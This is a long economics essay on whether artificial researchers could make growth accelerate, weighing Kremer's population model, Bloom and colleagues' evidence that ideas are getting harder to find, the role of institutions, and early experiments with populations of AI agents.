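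Kremer argued that random errors in the population estimates would hide the link between population and growth, not create it. If historians underestimate a population at one date, it looks both small and fast-growing, which is the opposite of what he predicted. But errors needn't be random when historians fill gaps with their own ideas of how populations grow, and a single wrong figure can change the result. If 170 million people were alive in AD 1, the population grew by an average of 0.037% a year over the previous 10,000 years and 0.073% over the next 1,600. Kremer also reprints an estimate for AD 1 with a midpoint of 300 million. With that figure, the two rates are 0.043% and 0.037%, and the acceleration disappears.

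Garfinkel concluded that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration. He also warned that Kremer's model might no longer predict acceleration with parameters from recent data, and the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use support his warning. With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and a land share of one-third, λ − sβ is −0.05, so growth would slow very slightly as population rose. With a land share of one-tenth, which Kremer also considers, the value is 0.51 and growth would accelerate strongly. The theory therefore allows growth to accelerate when ideas are getting harder to find, but only with some parameter values.

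Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied to Garfinkel that discarding the doubtful centuries removes only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. Growth also sped up after 1500, when the records are better. Roodman, in his reply to Garfinkel, accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, which may all be in the past. But he pointed out that separate episodes don't rule out another one, as Hanson's forecast shows.

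Even without accurate population figures, we can tell that prehistoric growth was slow. At just 0.1% a year, a single couple would have had 4 million descendants, the estimated world population in 10,000 BC, in about 14,500 years. Modern humans had existed for far longer than that by then, so their average growth rate must have been much lower. If the true population was ten times larger, reaching it would have taken only 2,300 more years. Growth was also clearly faster in 1960 than in 1800, and faster in 1800 than in 1500. The data can't establish whether growth accelerated smoothly between the Stone Age and 1500, the period that would best distinguish Kremer's account from Hanson's.

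### How the feedback broke

In the fuller version of Kremer's model, the acceleration of population growth ends without a disaster. Population can respond to better technology only as fast as people can raise children. While technology improved slowly, births kept up and income stayed near subsistence. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, income per person began to rise. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) describes this pattern in living standards, which rose very little for thousands of years and then dramatically in less than two centuries.

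As people became richer, they eventually chose to have fewer children. Demographers call the move from high to low birth and death rates the demographic transition. One explanation from economists is that when wages rise, especially women's wages, parents give up more income for the time they spend on childcare. Another is that modern work rewards education, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s.

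The transition broke one of the two links in the feedback between population and technology. More people could still produce more ideas, but better technology now made people richer instead of increasing their number.

The growth rate of income per person then levelled off. Kremer reports that it had risen from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century. In the United States, growth has averaged 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman, and around 2% over the 150 years that Jones considers. Trammell and Korinek call constant exponential growth a recent historical anomaly. Two centuries is a small part of the human record, though by far the best-measured part.

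The steadiness of growth is surprisingly hard to explain. In the models that Roodman studied, where people reinvest output in every input, including technology, growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate. Economists normally get a steady rate by assuming that something outside the model grows steadily. Jones assumes steady population growth, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in income growth. This is partly because a larger share of people became researchers, which kept research effort rising. That share can't rise forever, so the steady 2% growth may be a long temporary phase instead of the economy's natural pace.

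### If researchers could multiply again

With artificial researchers, the number of researchers could again grow with technology. The historical record gives some support to the idea that this could make growth speed up, but the feedback would have to be strong enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

On MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, research effort has to grow roughly ninefold, or a little over three doublings, each time technology doubles just to keep the growth rate from falling. If the number of artificial researchers only doubled each time, and human research stayed the same or mattered little, the growth rate would fall by about two-thirds with each doubling of technology. In Kremer's model, with a land share of one-third, the number of farmers grows eightfold per doubling because better technology feeds more people, who work more land more intensively. There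 is no guarantee that the number of artificial researchers would grow by a similar factor.

World population never grew much faster than 2% a year, which limited how quickly population and technology could increase each other. Machines could multiply much faster, but neither the population record nor the research record shows a jump to such rapid growth.

The population record reflects more than research, because each additional person could work, teach and buy things as well as invent. A larger population provided more people to test and use new ideas, and larger markets that made inventions worth paying for. An increase in artificial researchers alone would not automatically bring either.

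## How much of the growth came from adding researchers?

For the past century, economists can measure research more directly than by counting the whole population. American research effort rose about 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, yet productivity grew more slowly at the end of that period than at the start. On the usual interpretation, only about half of the progress, measured in doublings, would have happened without adding researchers.

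### Measuring research effort

Many growth models assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep technology improving by a constant percentage a year. Bloom and colleagues tested this by dividing growth rates by research effort, both for individual technologies and for the whole US economy. If the assumption were right, this ratio, called research productivity, would stay constant.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of men with at least four years of college. A $10 million budget, for example, counts as 100 researchers when their average income is $100,000 a year. Wages rise as technology improves, so without this adjustment, research would look less and less productive even if the same number of people kept producing the same growth.

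Weaker researchers count for less in this measure, as long as employers pay them less. But R&D budgets also buy laboratories and equipment, so the measure gives the number of people the whole budget could have hired. Equipment probably increased along with staff in most of these records, so these records can't show what would happen if the number of researchers multiplied but their equipment did not.

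Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results, which assumes that researchers don't duplicate each other's work. They argue that a lower value would shrink the measured decline in research productivity but not eliminate it. They also suspect that duplication is worse when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. If so, a sudden increase in artificial researchers would achieve less at first than these records of gradual growth suggest.

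### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort on chips by adding up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors per chip kept growing by about 35% a year. Each unit of research effort therefore produced one-eighteenth as much percentage growth in 2014 as in 1971, a decline of 6.8% a year.

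The size of the decline in research productivity depends on whose research is counted. Conglomerates such as Samsung do research on many things besides processors. Bloom and his co-authors found that productivity fell by a factor of between 8 and 26, depending on how much of the conglomerates' research spending they included. Intel's figures alone give a factor of 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so this mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

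The blog Nintil tried a different selection of firms, limited to TSMC and the companies that supply chipmakers with equipment. This excludes most chip design and focuses on the work of fitting more transistors onto chips. Research effort still rose about eightfold from 1995 to 2015. Nintil also considered whether Intel was simply inefficient, since AMD had improved its processors more per dollar, but concluded that no plausible selection of firms would give constant research productivity.

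American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Between 1969 and 2009, research on better seeds increased sixfold for wheat and 23-fold for corn and soybeans, but yields did not grow any faster. The increases are smaller, between 1.7-fold and 7.3-fold, if the count also includes research on crop protection, such as pesticides.

Medicine needs a different measure of progress because life expectancy doesn't grow exponentially. In the United States, it has risen roughly linearly since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured new drugs and years of life saved instead of percentage growth. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved each year showed little trend between 1970 and 2015, while pharmaceutical research rose ninefold.

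"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured research on particular diseases by counting publications. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one year. Publication counts are a rough measure of research effort, because researchers may simply have started to publish more. The years of life saved per trial also rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, which suggests that ideas in a field can become easier to find for a while.

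These cases might be unrepresentative, so Bloom and colleagues also followed American listed companies from 1980 onwards. They used growth in sales, employment, stock market value and revenue per worker as signs of new ideas. On average, research productivity fell about 9% a year, or by a factor of 2.5 every decade. This is the weakest part of their evidence, because sales rise and fall for many reasons besides new ideas, and a company that survives for 30 years tends to grow more slowly as it gets larger and older.

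### The whole economy

Even if every technology becomes harder to improve, growth might continue through entirely new ones, as when electricity followed steam. Economy-wide figures would include this effect. Bloom and colleagues compared TFP growth with research effort, which they measured from investment in "intellectual property products", a category that is mainly R&D but also includes software, books and films. Research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. TFP growth slowed by less than half, so most of the fall in research productivity reflects added research effort that did not bring faster growth.

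The total could mislead in the opposite direction. As an economy grows, it makes more kinds of products, so the total number of researchers could rise even if the number working on each product, and their productivity, stayed constant. The studies of chips and crops were meant to test this, and they found that research effort rose steeply even for a single product.

The American figures also leave out foreign research, even though American firms use it. Bloom and colleagues doubt that including it would change the basic result. Nintil cites a later study by Böeing and Hünermund that applied Bloom and colleagues' method to firms in Germany and China and also found falling research productivity.

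### Estimates of β

These results give estimates of β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the technology's yearly growth. For chips, that is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the whole economy, it is about 5% divided by 1.5%, or a little over 3.

| Case | Years | Increase in research effort | Change in research productivity per year | β |
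|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.1% | 3.4 |
| Chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 5- to 23-fold | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 7- to 23-fold | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 2- to 6-fold | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 1.7- to 11-fold | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
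| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5% | no estimate |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5- to 24-fold | −3.7% to −7.2% | no estimate |
| Listed firms | 3 decades | 1.6- to 4-fold | −4.5% to −14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 |

(The ranges come from different measures of effort or, for firms, of growth. The β values are from the 2017 working paper. The published version lowered the estimate for the whole economy to 3.1, the figure given earlier. Medicine has no β because its output isn't a percentage growth rate.)

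Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, even though β is much lower for chips. Chips improved so quickly that even a small increase in difficulty per doubling added up. A doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of transistors per chip, but only about a third of a doubling of TFP. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept spending more on chip research because so many industries wanted better computers.

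The cotton estimates show how unreliable a single β can be. Taken literally, a β of −0.9 would mean that a fixed number of cotton researchers could make yields grow faster and faster. More likely, weather, farming practices and the choice of which research to count affected the result, especially since research effort on that measure rose only 1.7-fold.

### Progress with a fixed number of researchers

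Suppose chip companies had kept research effort at its 1971 level. With effort fixed, the idea production function gives

level after t years ÷ starting level = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate at the start. With β = 0.2, g = 35% and t = 43 years, the number of transistors per chip would have increased about 1,000-fold by 2014. With steady 35% growth, it increased about 3.4 million-fold. In other words, the industry would have achieved 10 doublings instead of 22, and by 2014 chips would have been improving by less than 9% a year. The same calculation for the whole economy also gives a little under half of the actual doublings.

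These results assume that λ is 1, although the historical data determine only the ratio of λ to β. If λ were 0.1 and β were 0.02, the ratio would be the same, but a fixed number of chip researchers would have achieved 19 of the 22 doublings. Adding researchers might therefore have contributed anything from very little to somewhat more than half of the doublings, depending on how much each extra researcher achieved.

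Research productivity has fallen even as tools have improved. Chip designers in 2014 had far better computers than their predecessors in 1971, but their measured research productivity was 18 times lower. The estimates of β therefore already include whatever help researchers got from technology. Nintil acknowledges having no good explanation for why problems should become harder faster than tools become better. Without one, it is difficult to know whether the historical pattern would continue with very different researchers.

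### Is exponential growth the right baseline?

Some critics accept the numbers but question whether they are surprising. DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, called it "rather odd" to treat exponential growth as the normal case. By his count, chips had gone through 25 doublings since the early 1970s and become 32 million times as dense. In an early draft of the Bloom study, research effort had risen 25-fold. He saw no reason to be surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million took 25 times as many researchers as going from one to two.

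Chip researchers became far more productive if progress is measured in transistors added rather than percentage growth. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors per chip grew 3.4 million-fold while research effort grew 18-fold, so each unit of effort added almost 200,000 times as many transistors a year at the end of the period as at the start.

This objection works for chips because their β is below 1. At β = 1, a given amount of research adds the same absolute amount each time, so a fixed number of researchers produces linear growth. When β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too. For the whole economy, TFP rose about three- or fourfold while research productivity fell 41-fold, so the absolute gain per unit of research effort fell more than tenfold. Most of the crops also have a β well above 1. In these cases, improvement became harder by DeLong's standard too.

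The choice of baseline affects whether we say chip ideas became "harder to find", but it doesn't change the forecast for artificial researchers. The percentage growth from a fixed amount of research fell as chips improved, and artificial researchers would face the same decline unless their number or ability kept growing.

In AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, AI researcher François Chollet argues that science has made roughly linear progress with exponentially growing resources. The number of scientists and papers has grown exponentially, but he argues that these figures measure the resources science consumes rather than its output. To measure output, he cites attempts to rate the significance of discoveries in fields such as physics, biology and medicine. If progress were exponential, later decades should contain many more significant discoveries than earlier ones,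 and Chollet says they don't.

This may conflict less with the evidence for exponential technological growth than it seems to. If each important discovery improves a technology by a certain percentage, as ideas do in Bloom and colleagues' definition, a steady flow of discoveries produces exponential growth. Significance ratings also depend on judgement, and experts may not yet recognise which recent discoveries will matter most.

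Chollet uses the pattern to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would rapidly improve themselves. He says science already improves its own tools. The internet, for example, came out of science and helped scientists communicate, but progress did not explode. Researchers must learn more before reaching the frontier, and they need more expensive experiments because earlier scientists have done the easier ones.

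Chollet's examples are good evidence that better tools alone haven't made scientific progress accelerate, but they don't show what happens when better technology also increases the number of researchers. Better laboratories and the internet made scientists more productive, but people still had to raise and train each new scientist. He acknowledges that the comparison with science is not a mathematical proof.

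### Are ideas harder to find, or is growth?

Another criticism is that the Bloom study infers ideas from growth rather than observing them, so anything else that slows growth looks like a fall in research productivity. Suppose a firm grows 5% a year, with 3 points coming from its research and 2 from general economic conditions. If conditions worsen and subtract 1 point instead of adding 2, the firm's growth drops to 2%. If its R&D spending is unchanged, its research productivity appears to fall by 60%, even though its research still contributes 3 points.

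In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked 45 years of patents to data on American firms to study separately how research turns into patents and how patents relate to growth. They found that patents per unit of R&D had risen on average, and that the relationship between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its output per worker had stayed fairly steady. The growth that remained after they accounted for patents had declined.

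Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports that, in the 2025 version, the average firm's ratio of patents to R&D spending had risen by 50% since 1977, but the ratio varied so much that the increase might have been due to chance. Breakthrough patents per dollar of R&D had tripled. These are patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on them. But the stock market value of the average patent had fallen.

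This is useful evidence, but the amount of technological progress per patent can vary. Firms can change how readily they apply for patents, or split one invention into several applications. The breakthrough measure partly addresses this problem by identifying influential patents. But an invention can influence many later ones and still produce a smaller percentage improvement than earlier inventions did.

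The chip record is especially hard to explain by a failure to turn ideas into growth, because growth didn't slow. Transistor counts kept growing at about 35% a year, but sustaining that rate took 18 times the research effort. The explanation is more plausible for crops. Asterisk points out that yields could stagnate if farmers were slow to adopt better seeds, even if plant breeders were as productive as ever.

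The findings of Fort and colleagues also don't imply that a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth. They found a steady relationship between *growth* in patents and growth in output per worker. If patents rise in proportion to R&D, a firm with constant R&D would get roughly the same number of patents each year, and on this evidence those patents would contribute less and less to its growth.

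The predicted effect of a large increase in research would change. According to Asterisk, the study found that patents still rise roughly in proportion to a firm's R&D, as they did in the 1980s. This is some evidence for a λ close to 1, although data on individual firms may miss duplication between them. Artificial researchers might then produce many more inventions without making the economy grow much faster. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* concludes that if the number of ideas wasn't what held growth back, millions of artificial geniuses might not bring a productivity boom.

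### Did the average researcher become less able?

Part of the decline in research productivity might come from changes in who does research, rather than from ideas getting harder to find. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that as research expanded to a larger share of the workforce, it drew in people with less talent for it. They estimate from earnings data that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially. If so, effective research effort has grown less than the official totals suggest, and ideas have become harder to find more slowly than estimates based on those totals suggest.

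Bloom and colleagues thought they had largely dealt with this by dividing R&D spending by wages, since less able researchers should earn less. But pay may not follow research ability closely. The average graduate may also have become less able as more people went to college. If so, the average graduate wage they used rose less than the pay of an equally able person, and dividing by it overstates the growth of research effort. They got similar results when they divided by GDP per person instead.

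If researchers' average ability had halved since the 1930s and wages had not reflected this at all, US research effort would have risen 11- or 12-fold instead of 23-fold, and β would be about 2.8 instead of 3.4. The returns to research would be noticeably better, but ideas would still be getting much harder to find.

A rising share of people doing research lowers researchers' average ability, but this decline should end once the share stops rising. For the same growth in the number of human researchers, long-run technological growth could therefore be somewhat faster than the historical figures imply.

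Adding artificial researchers doesn't have to make the workforce less talented on average, because the thousandth copy of an AI system is exactly as able as the first. Estimates from human history would then understate what additional artificial researchers could achieve. However, identical copies might be more likely than people to pursue the same ideas, which would lower λ.

### If the number of human researchers stops growing

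Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the US economy halves every 13 years. It would not keep halving that quickly if research effort stopped growing, because technology would then advance more slowly and difficulty would increase more slowly too. Growth would still decline. If technology had been growing steadily, its growth rate would halve in

1 / (λ × past growth rate of research effort)

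years. With λ = 1, that gives about 15 years for chips, where effort grew 6.8% a year, and 23 years for the US economy, where it grew 4.3%. With the lower values in the earlier example, it was 33 years. If λ is close to zero, as in the rival theories, growth could stay almost constant for centuries.

On the usual model, if the number of human researchers stopped growing, artificial researchers would have to do more and more research just to keep growth steady.

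A falling population makes the outlook worse. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones, who co-wrote the Bloom study, found that in the standard models living standards stop rising as the population shrinks towards zero. He called this outcome the "Empty Planet".

This table shows the earlier example with a shrinking number of researchers (λ = 0.75, β = 2.4, and technology initially growing 1.25% a year).

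| Number of human researchers | Technology after 100 years | Growth rate by then | Technology in the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4% a year | 3.5 times the starting level | 1.25% | No limit |
| Stays constant | 1.8 times | 0.31% | No limit, but growth keeps slowing |
| Falls 1% a year | 1.6 times | 0.19% | Never reaches twice the starting level |

Technology in the last row would still approach a limit even if ideas weren't getting harder to find. If β were zero and λ were 1, the growth rate would fall by 1% a year, in step with the number of researchers, and technology would approach a limit of 3.5 times its starting level.

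## What did institutions and markets contribute, and would artificial researchers need them?

The researchers in the historical record already had journals, laboratories, universities, investors and customers. The idea production function includes all of these in θ, the constant that sets how much a given amount of research achieves. AI systems could probably take over many of these roles, such as checking results and passing on skills. But demand, ownership and legal authority still come from people, some of whom cancelled data centres and paused AI training in 2026.

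### Shared and criticised knowledge

Many societies have had bursts of invention that petered out. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) that this happened because inventors often knew that a technique worked but not why. They therefore struggled to improve it or apply it elsewhere. Nicolas Appert, a French confectioner, learned to preserve food in sealed, heated containers around 1800, some six decades before Louis Pasteur's work on microbes explained why the heat mattered.

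In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Mokyr argues that Europe escaped this pattern through a network of scholars who called themselves the Republic of Letters. They wrote to each other across borders, published their findings in return for credit, and attacked each other's claims. Rulers found it hard to suppress an idea because its author could move to a neighbouring state. By the eighteenth century, engineers and manufacturers were drawing on the same body of knowledge.

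Europe industrialised only once, so nobody can test the whole account, but parts of it have some support. In *Human Capital and Industrialization* (2015), Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer counted subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a French reference work published from the 1750s. Towns with more subscribers per person grew faster once France began to industrialise, but not before.

The First World War provides a cleaner test, because the war and the boycott that followed cut off scientists on each side from the other side's recent work. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, 2018) compares scientists who had relied on foreign research with those who had relied on research from home. The first group published fewer papers in leading journals and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. Their training had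 not changed, so the most likely cause is that they had lost access to other people's results.

Sharing and criticism may not require people. Artificial researchers in one company can read each other's records within seconds, and a computer can check a formal mathematical proof without a human referee. But checking most claims outside mathematics requires an experiment. The sharing also doesn't extend beyond the company. Members of the Republic of Letters published to gain a reputation, whereas an AI developer decides what its systems may disclose and has commercial reasons to keep the best results secret.

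### Laboratories, patents and public money

Most inventors worked alone or in small workshops until the late nineteenth century. German dye makers began to hire chemists in large numbers around that time, and Thomas Edison opened his Menlo Park laboratory in 1876. A company laboratory could pay for equipment and for years of failed attempts that would have ruined an individual. AT&T's laboratory, Bell Labs, produced the transistor in 1947.

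Technological progress took more than producing ideas. In 1956, AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) found that other inventors, especially young and small companies, then built on those patents more often. The increase occurred only in fields where other firms were free to compete, and not in telecommunications equipment, which AT&T still controlled.

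Patents seem to have influenced what people invented more than how much they invented. Petra Moser's *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (2005) compared exhibits at two nineteenth-century world's fairs and found no clear sign that countries without patent laws were less inventive. But inventors in those countries concentrated on fields such as scientific instruments, where they could protect a design by keeping it secret.

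Governments contributed as customers as well as funders. John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) gives figures for the first years of the integrated circuit:

| Year | Average price of an integrated circuit | Military share of US production |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1964 | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1966 | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 37% |

Missile and spacecraft programmes needed small, light electronics, so in 1962 they were willing to pay $50 for a component that did too little to be worth that price to ordinary businesses. Their orders gave manufacturers a reason to expand and improve production, and the price fell about 95% in six years. The table can't separate the effects of those orders and of research, for the same reason that an experience curve can't. But the commercial market grew only after military buyers had paid for the expensive early versions.

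An artificial researcher needs no salary or royalties to keep working, but its owner has to pay for computing power and will want a return. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled that only a natural person can be an inventor under American patent law. A company whose AI systems made a discovery with no significant human contribution might therefore have to rely on secrecy. If Moser's results also apply to artificial researchers, this would push their work towards inventions that are easy to keep secret.

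### The semiconductor roadmap

A chip factory depends on machines, chemicals and design software from many suppliers, most of whom must start work years before the chips exist. If the light source supplier expects the next generation of chips in two years and the lens supplier expects it in four, one of them will lose money. A shared forecast makes it safer for each to invest.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), argued that steady technological trends are partly self-fulfilling. Companies expect their rivals to keep up with the trend, so they invest enough to keep up too, and the trend continues. Gordon Moore came to describe his own law in similar terms.

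In 1992, the American chip industry began to write down its expectations in the Semiconductor Industry Association's roadmap, which set out what each future generation of chips would require and when. The roadmap included problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. Asian and European companies joined the effort later in the decade.

The roadmap can't explain Moore's law as a whole, because it came 27 years after Moore's first forecast. Belief in the law can't explain how the trend began, since Moore based his 1965 forecast on growth that had already happened. Most technologies that improve exponentially also have no famous law for companies to follow. Ethan Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, concluded that foreign competition played a critical part in keeping up the early pace. This doesn't contradict MacKenzie, because a company that expects rivals to follow the trend has more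 reason to follow it too. But it means the expectation depended on a real threat of losing customers.

The roadmap may have sped up the trend. Early editions planned for a new manufacturing generation every three years. In the mid-1990s, leading companies moved to a two-year cycle, partly because they treated the published dates as targets to beat. Each generation roughly doubled the number of transistors that fit in a given area, so the shorter cycle raised density growth from about 23% a year to 35%. Competition was also intense in those years, and how much of the speedup came from the roadmap is unknown.

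Agreeing on a target did not let the semiconductor industry overcome physical limits. The 2001 edition of its roadmap forecast that parts of a processor would run at almost 29 gigahertz by 2016, and the whole industry planned on that figure. The fastest ordinary processors in 2016 ran at a little over 4 gigahertz, because faster ones would have produced too much heat.

By the time the last edition of the international roadmap appeared in 2016, only four companies still made the most advanced chips, and coordination had begun to move into private deals. In 2012, for example, Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to put €1.38 billion into research at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits, and to buy 23% of its shares.

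AI systems could draw up a roadmap, perhaps a better one than industry committees did. But a forecast coordinates an industry only when the people who control the money act on it. Three competitors trusted ASML with their money because they received shares and had contracts that courts would enforce. Artificial researchers could help write such contracts, but companies would still be the parties to them.

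### Training and teamwork

Each new generation of human researchers has to learn what earlier generations discovered, which Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he found that Nobel prizewinners and notable inventors began their research careers at about age 23 at the start of the twentieth century and about 31 at the end. They did not make up for the later start by achieving more in old age.

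If a career ends at 65, starting at 31 instead of 23 shortens it by about a fifth, so society has to train more people to keep the same number at work. The later start doesn't explain the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured, because they counted people only while they were employed in research.

Specialisation is more likely to affect research productivity itself. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Jones found that American inventors had become less likely to move between fields and more likely to work in teams. When a problem requires more knowledge than one person can master, several people have to cooperate, and they spend part of their time explaining things to each other.

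A developer trains an AI model once and can then run as many copies as its hardware allows. No copy has to spend 31 years growing up and studying, and one model can know something about every field. This could make β lower for artificial researchers than for people, but only to the extent that ideas became harder to find because there was more to learn. If ideas became harder to find because earlier researchers took the easy ones, or because experiments grew more expensive, skipping those years of training wouldn't help. Historical estimates of β combine these causes.

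AI might also change the human teams that remain. In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026) models a laboratory in which a leader supplies judgement and the other members carry out the work. AI makes that work cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more of it, but AI also does tasks that members used to do. If AI costs a tenth as much as a person and does half of the tasks, then with the paper's main parameter values, the cost of a unit of work falls 45%. The laboratory does about four and a half times as much work and employs a little over twice as many people besides the leader. Employment starts to fall only once AI does more than about 93% of the work. If no task needs a person, employment eventually falls to zero, leaving only the leader to direct the machines.

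Fourie followed 2,279 senior researchers through 36,186 preprints and found no detectable effect of AI on the number of authors per paper up to the end of 2025. That was probably too early to expect one. In a survey in February and March 2026, only 20% of quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. In the model, the peak for the most automatable fields comes around 2028 if researchers adopt AI almost completely. If adoption levels off between 80% and 100% of the tasks that AI can do, the chance of any peak is only about half.

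The model treats the leader's judgement as fixed, but Fourie raises the possibility that people may acquire it by doing the routine work that AI would take over. A laboratory could then look more productive for decades while no longer training people who could run it. Whether that would matter in the long run depends on whether AI systems develop the same judgement in some other way.

### Large connected populations

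In the comparison of regions that lost contact after the ice age, Tasmania was the one that lost skills. Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed a model of how this can happen. In every generation, people try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most of them do worse, but a few surpass their model through luck or a new idea, and in a larger population the best attempt is likely to be better. The average skill changes each generation by

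b × (ln N + 0.577) − a

where N is the number of learners, a is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and b is how much the copies vary. The skill survives only if this is zero or more, which requires a population of at least e^(a/b − 0.577). If a is eight times b, that is about 1,700 people. If the skill is harder to copy and a is ten times b, it is about 12,400. Tasmania's few thousand people could then have kept the easier skill and lost the harder one.

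Evidence from real societies is mixed on whether larger populations have more complex technology. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, 2010) compared fishing and shellfishing tools on ten islands or island groups before large-scale European contact. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. But *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Krist Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) argued that the link often fails elsewhere. Among hunter-gatherers, for example, local environmental risks seem to predict the variety of tools better than population size does.

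Experiments can rule out differences in climate as an explanation. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game. The players had learned to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net, and could copy others in their group. Small groups tended to get worse at making the net, while larger groups were more likely to keep both skills and improve them.

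Too much contact between people can hinder innovation. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd gave people a problem whose best solutions required combining discoveries from different lines of work. Fully connected groups copied the first good answer and stopped exploring alternatives. Partly separated groups kept a wider variety of approaches and eventually reached more complex solutions.

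Groups can even improve a technology that none of their members understands. Derex and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, asked chains of people to adjust the weights on a wheel so that it would roll down a track faster. Each person saw the previous person's last attempts. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the participants' understanding of why did not improve. Copying and selection can therefore produce some progress without the kind of explanation that Mokyr emphasises, at least on a simple task with a clear score.

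AI systems don't need a large population to preserve a skill, because a digital copy is nearly exact. In Henrich's terms, a is close to zero. This advantage doesn't extend to combining ideas. A thousand copies that share every result at once resemble Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups, and they begin with less variety than a thousand people would. Their developer could partly address this by keeping teams of AI systems apart for a while, which is much easier than isolating people.

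### Do groups of AI agents accumulate discoveries?

Researchers have begun to test this directly, though mostly with games and simulated societies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which AI agents played a game where they could give resources to each other. After each of ten generations, the most successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no comparison group without selection, so the changes may have come from new agents' built-in tendencies rather than from what they inherited. All three models are also long out of date.

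*GlossoGen* (2026) studied agents that developed their own languages while working together. Some of these languages passed to new agents, including agents that could not have constructed them alone. This is an important sign of cumulative culture, because later generations can start from a point they couldn't have reached by themselves. The study treats this as evidence that current models have the ingredients for accumulation over many generations, but does not claim to have observed it.

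The conditions agents work under seem to matter as much as their ability. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents in a simulated environment sometimes extended each other's creations and set up rules and institutions. In other runs, their societies collapsed or stopped building on earlier work. Sustained building required some pressure from the environment, limits on what each agent could hold in mind, and shared objects that outlasted individual agents. Having more agents, or more intelligent and creative ones, was not enough on its own. Human societies meet these three conditions without anyone arranging it, but a developer might have to design them into a population of AI agents.

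The experiment closest to technological research is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrote its own software. The system kept an archive of earlier versions and could return to any of them. Over 80 rounds, the share of programming problems it solved on a standard test rose from 20% to 50%, although the underlying AI model stayed the same. A variant that always built on the latest version did worse. Discoveries accumulated, but people had chosen the test, and a computer could score each version automatically. In most research, evaluating a new idea is slower and more expensive.

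On this evidence, AI agents can preserve and extend each other's work in narrow settings that people set up for them. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether a population of agents can keep a whole field advancing for decades.

### Who pays for the hardware?

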